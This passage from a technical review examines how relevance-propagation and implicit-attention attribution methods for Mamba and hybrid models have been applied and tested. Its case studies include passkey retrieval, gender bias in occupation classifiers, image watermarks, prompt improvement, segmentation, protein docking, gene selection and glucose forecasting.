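Relevance propagation doesn't have this problem. One could use MambaLRP's rules in the recurrent layers and AttnLRP's in the attention layers. Lee and Millan Arias's software handles nearly every operation in Mamba and all those in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, but none of their 15 test models combines attention and state-space layers.

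The choice of attention rule may matter more in hybrids than in image transformers. Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B can build the query that a softmax layer uses to look up an answer. If the backward pass holds the attention weights constant, that query gets no relevance, so the words of the question get none through this path.

AttnLRP would give the question's words some relevance. In the earlier two-token example, suppose the attention layer's output has a relevance of 1, all of it from the first token. Half goes to the attention weight, 0.12 remains after the softmax, and half of that, 0.06, reaches the query. The recurrent layers can then pass it back to the question. But 6% may be too small a share for the words that determined which entry the model read, since a different question would have produced a different answer.

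DeltaTrace also assigns credit to queries and keys, and its removal tests on Qwen3.5-9B are direct evidence of faithfulness in a hybrid language model. But those tests compare methods on that one model, so they don't show whether a hybrid is harder to explain than a transformer.

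## What have these attributions been used to find?

Most published uses of these attributions present the map without an independent measurement to check it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to look for misplaced evidence, gender bias, watermarks and long-range memory. They do not report editing the input in any of these cases to see whether the output changed as expected from the map. Independent measurements are more common when the attribution is used to make something else, such as a prompt or an object mask.

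### A right answer from the wrong place

In a passkey test, a model reads a long text of filler sentences, such as "The grass is green", with one number hidden among them. It then has to complete the phrase "The passkey is" with that number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran this test on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used texts of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and placed the number at eleven different depths.

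One text began with "Pass the key to room 6300" and later gave 6300 as the passkey. The tokeniser splits this number into "6" and "300". The model generated the correct "300", which an accuracy score would count as a success, but MambaLRP traced it to the room number instead of the passkey sentence.

To detect such cases, they introduced explanation-based retrieval accuracy (XRA), which compares the positions of the two tokens with the highest MambaLRP scores to the passkey's position. They use two tokens because the token just before the generated one usually scores highest, and the evidence for the number usually ranks second. With only the top token, XRA would be low in most examples, even when the model relied on the passkey. Using many more tokens would produce more accidental hits. If the passkey sentences cover 20 tokens of a 2,048-token text, at least one of two random positions would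 fall within them about 2% of the time, compared with about 18% for twenty random positions.

In the main test, the highlighted tokens generally matched the passkey's position. When they don't match, either the model used other evidence or MambaLRP misidentified the evidence it used, and XRA can't distinguish the two. Changing the room number to 6400 would help, because if the model still answered 6300, the room number wasn't decisive.

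The example is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the map explains only the "300". The model had already written "6", so it could complete the number correctly by copying from any of its several occurrences in the text. To tell whether the model had picked out the passkey, we would need to know how it chose the "6". The words "The passkey is" may also have influenced the choice through the selection parameters, to which MambaLRP assigns no relevance.

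### Gendered words in biographies

For the gender study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used classifiers that assign short biographies to medical occupations. They took the five most relevant tokens for each prediction and calculated what share were gendered words. The figures for the three transformers come from a 2023 study by Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues.

| Model | "Surgeon" | "Nurse" |
|---|---|---|
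| GPT-2 base | 14% | 24% |
| T5 base | 10% | 11% |
| RoBERTa base | 1% | 6% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.1% | 4.2% |

All the gendered words in the "nurse" explanations for Mamba-130M were female. A 5.8% share is about one such word in every three or four biographies.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the transformers do, and that the larger Mamba model may be less biased than the smaller one. The gap to GPT-2 is large, but RoBERTa's rounded figures are the same as Mamba-130M's. Two Mamba models are too few to establish a trend with size.

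The table doesn't give a base rate for gendered tokens. If 6% of the tokens in nurses' biographies were gendered, a random ranking would also give 6%. How a tokeniser splits words can also affect the count. In one biography, Mamba's tokeniser splits "NURSE PRACTITIONER" into seven pieces, enough to fill the top five and exclude "she".

On the same biographies, MambaLRP had a ΔA_F of 3.9 for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one, while random rankings scored about zero. These scores support the rankings only indirectly, because they show that the rankings are useful on average but don't show that gendered words have the effect the table suggests. A direct test would swap "she" and "he" and count how many predictions change.

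### A watermark and a distant year

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained Vim-Small's predictions on ImageNet photographs, one of which had a Chinese watermark. MambaLRP assigned the watermark relevance for the predicted class, while the other methods missed it or showed only part of it. If the model relied on the watermark, this would be a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Erasing the watermark and measuring the logit again would show how much it mattered, but the paper doesn't report this test. The methods' disagreement doesn't settle whether the model relied on the watermark, although MambaLRP's better record in perturbation tests makes its map more credible.

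In the long-context study described earlier, the ten most relevant tokens for each word that Mamba-130M generated were mostly near the end of the input, but others were spread throughout the text. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence with an album's release date and generated "1972". MambaLRP highlighted earlier dates in the text, including evidence for that year.

The example is more convincing than the distribution of positions, because the list always contains ten tokens and even a random ranking would place many of them thousands of tokens back. Changing the highlighted year would directly test the explanation in the album example. A test of the whole set could remove everything more than 2,000 tokens back and count how many generated words change. The study reports neither test, so it doesn't measure how often Mamba depends on distant text.

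### What an auditor could do with such a map

The answer was correct, so nothing in the output would make an auditor suspicious, and the text had about 2,000 tokens to search. The map of the room number narrows the search to one phrase, which the auditor can test with one edit and one more run of the model.

A map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. An auditor who had only the other methods' maps of the watermarked photograph could have missed the problem. Similarly, the low figures for Mamba-1.4B don't show that it is free of gender bias. The count would miss a pronoun that ranked sixth in every biography, and it would miss first names if the list of gendered words didn't include them.

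The auditor also couldn't estimate how common a problem is from one example. The watermark map covers a single photograph, and finding out how many predictions depend on watermarks would require adding and removing them on many images. To find out whether the occupation classifier treats male and female nurses differently, the auditor would need its error rates for both groups, which a token map doesn't contain.

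### Better prompts and object masks

Wolf and colleagues used attributions to improve a model's answers. They adopted AMPLIFY, a method by Krishna and colleagues that adds explanations to the worked examples in a prompt. A smaller proxy model, here Mamba with 790 million parameters, provides the attributions, and the prompt points out the words that they rate as important. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ordinary prompts and with AMPLIFY, using either scan-only or full-block matrices:

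| Model | Prompt | Snarks | CommonsenseQA | Formal Fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | Ordinary | 44.54 | 52.15 | 40.13 |
| 1.3B | AMPLIFY, scan only | 53.11 | 53.55 | 44.28 |
| 1.3B | AMPLIFY, full block | 56.15 | 54.72 | 45.22 |
| 2.8B | Ordinary | 48.75 | 53.11 | 44.67 |
| 2.8B | AMPLIFY, scan only | 58.10 | 56.10 | 47.80 |
| 2.8B | AMPLIFY, full block | 60.02 | 56.08 | 47.86 |

With full-block matrices, the average gain over ordinary prompts is 6.1 percentage points. The paper's text gives 9.8%, which doesn't match its table. The advantage over scan-only matrices averages 1.2 points and nearly disappears for the larger model on two of the three tasks.

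Accuracy can be measured without trusting the attribution map, but it was very low to begin with. In Snarks the model picks which of two similar statements is sarcastic, and in Formal Fallacies it judges whether an argument is valid, so guessing would score about 50% on both. Accuracy on Snarks rose from 44.54%, which is below chance, to 56.15%, which is slightly above it. Every score on Formal Fallacies is below chance. Part of the gain may come from prompts that make the model answer in the right format.

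The results also provide little evidence about faithfulness, because the attributions explain the proxy model while a different model answers the questions. Highlighted words can help that model even if the proxy barely used them. The comparison doesn't include prompts that highlight random words, which would show how much the choice of words matters.

The second application is weakly supervised segmentation, which outlines objects using a classifier trained only on labels of which objects each image contains. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Vim-Small on the Pascal VOC 2012 photographs and turned its Mamba-Attribution maps into object masks. The masks reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 52.11% against human outlines. Class activation maps, a standard method, reached 35.99% on the transformer DeiT-Small, and ToCo, which uses training objectives designed for this task, reached 61.10%.

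The results varied widely between objects. Mamba-Attribution scored 77% on aeroplanes, where the class activation maps scored 18%, but only 21% on dogs, where the maps scored 55%. The maps were also a weak baseline. In the earlier segmentation test on ImageNet, the transformer's own class-specific attribution came within two points of Mamba's, but Wolf and colleagues didn't use it here.

Outlines drawn by people are an independent check that the masks are useful. As in the ImageNet test, they don't show whether the maps are faithful to the classifier, since it may recognise boats partly by the water around them.

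### Proteins

Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, applied implicit attention to a model that predicts whether a proposed fit between two proteins resembles the real one. PUMBA turns the contact surfaces into images of properties such as shape, charge and hydropathy (how strongly a surface repels or attracts water). A separate Vim encoder processes each group of properties, and a final encoder combines the results. The attention maps can therefore show which pixels and which properties have large weights.

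For one protein complex, hydropathy received the largest weights in PUMBA, as it had in PIsToN, the transformer-based model that PUMBA replaces. The highlighted places on the protein were mostly hydrophobic, and Shirali and Narasimhan take this as confirmation that the model attends to the right regions.

That conclusion is too strong. A method that simply picked the brightest pixels of a hydropathy image could also find hydrophobic places. The paper doesn't report what share of the whole interface is hydrophobic, so it's unclear whether the highlighted places are unusual. Agreement with PIsToN adds little, since both models learned from the same data. The maps average the weights over heads and layers, which leaves out the values and the effect on the final score. Even the printed threshold looks wrong, because keeping pixels with a z-score of at least −1.96 would normally keep almost all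 of them. (They probably meant +1.96.)

PUMBA ranked candidates better than PIsToN on several benchmarks. On Dockground, for example, its top choice was acceptable in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for PIsToN. These results support the model, but they don't show that its maps are accurate. Blanking out the hydropathy images and ranking the candidates again would test the explanation.

### Genes and medicine

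In *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, Balan and Feng (2026) trained a Mamba classifier to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 5,000 genes, then ranked the genes by the size of the plain gradient. To test the ranking, they trained the same kind of classifier on only the top 50 genes. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour above a random normal sample, was 0.832, compared with 0.903 for the classifier trained on all 5,000.

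The 50 genes included 16 with known links to breast cancer, but also muscle genes and general immune markers. When a language model reduced the list to 17 genes, the AUC rose to 0.927, although the model, DeepSeek-R1, had discarded 10 of the 16 known cancer genes.

Retraining tests whether a list of genes is useful to a new model, not whether the original model relied on it. A faithful list could do badly on this test if several of its genes carry the same information. The experiment also used only one split of the data, with about 23 normal samples in the test set, and included no random sets of 50 genes for comparison. All three classifiers were less accurate than always answering "tumour", which would be right about 91% of the time. The result is a reason not to treat a gradient ranking as a list of biomarkers, but the experiment didn't test MambaLRP or implicit attention.

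*SSM-CGM* (2025) uses implicit attention in a Mamba-2 model that forecasts blood glucose for people with diabetes. It turns the matrix entries into positive weights on earlier time steps that sum to 1. With the simplest setting and a single channel, the row (0.9, −1.64, 2) would become about (0.20, 0.36, 0.44). The weights keep the strength of the negative entry but lose its sign, so they don't show a user whether an earlier reading raised or lowered the forecast.

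The model also produces "what-if" forecasts, for example for a higher planned heart rate. These directly measure how the forecast responds to a change in the plan, but they don't check the weights on past readings. The patient may also respond differently from the model.

Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps for chest X-rays with human gaze and found an instability in MambaLRP that matters for medical use. Its maps overlapped less with human gaze on the training images (0.74) than on the test images (0.82). The other eleven combinations of model and explanation method were stable, so they suspect a numerical problem in how MambaLRP handles the model's scan operation.

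Research on transformers offers a stronger test. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, co-written by MambaLRP's first author, simulated cells with 128 genes, so the true regulatory links between genes were known. It trained a model to predict the effects of changing one gene's activity and compared the model's relevance scores with those links. It also included models with random weights, because a network's architecture could produce some of the pattern without learning. The conclusions still depended strongly on the choice of biological reference, baseline and null model. None of the Mamba applications described here had a known mechanism or a random-weight model to compare with.
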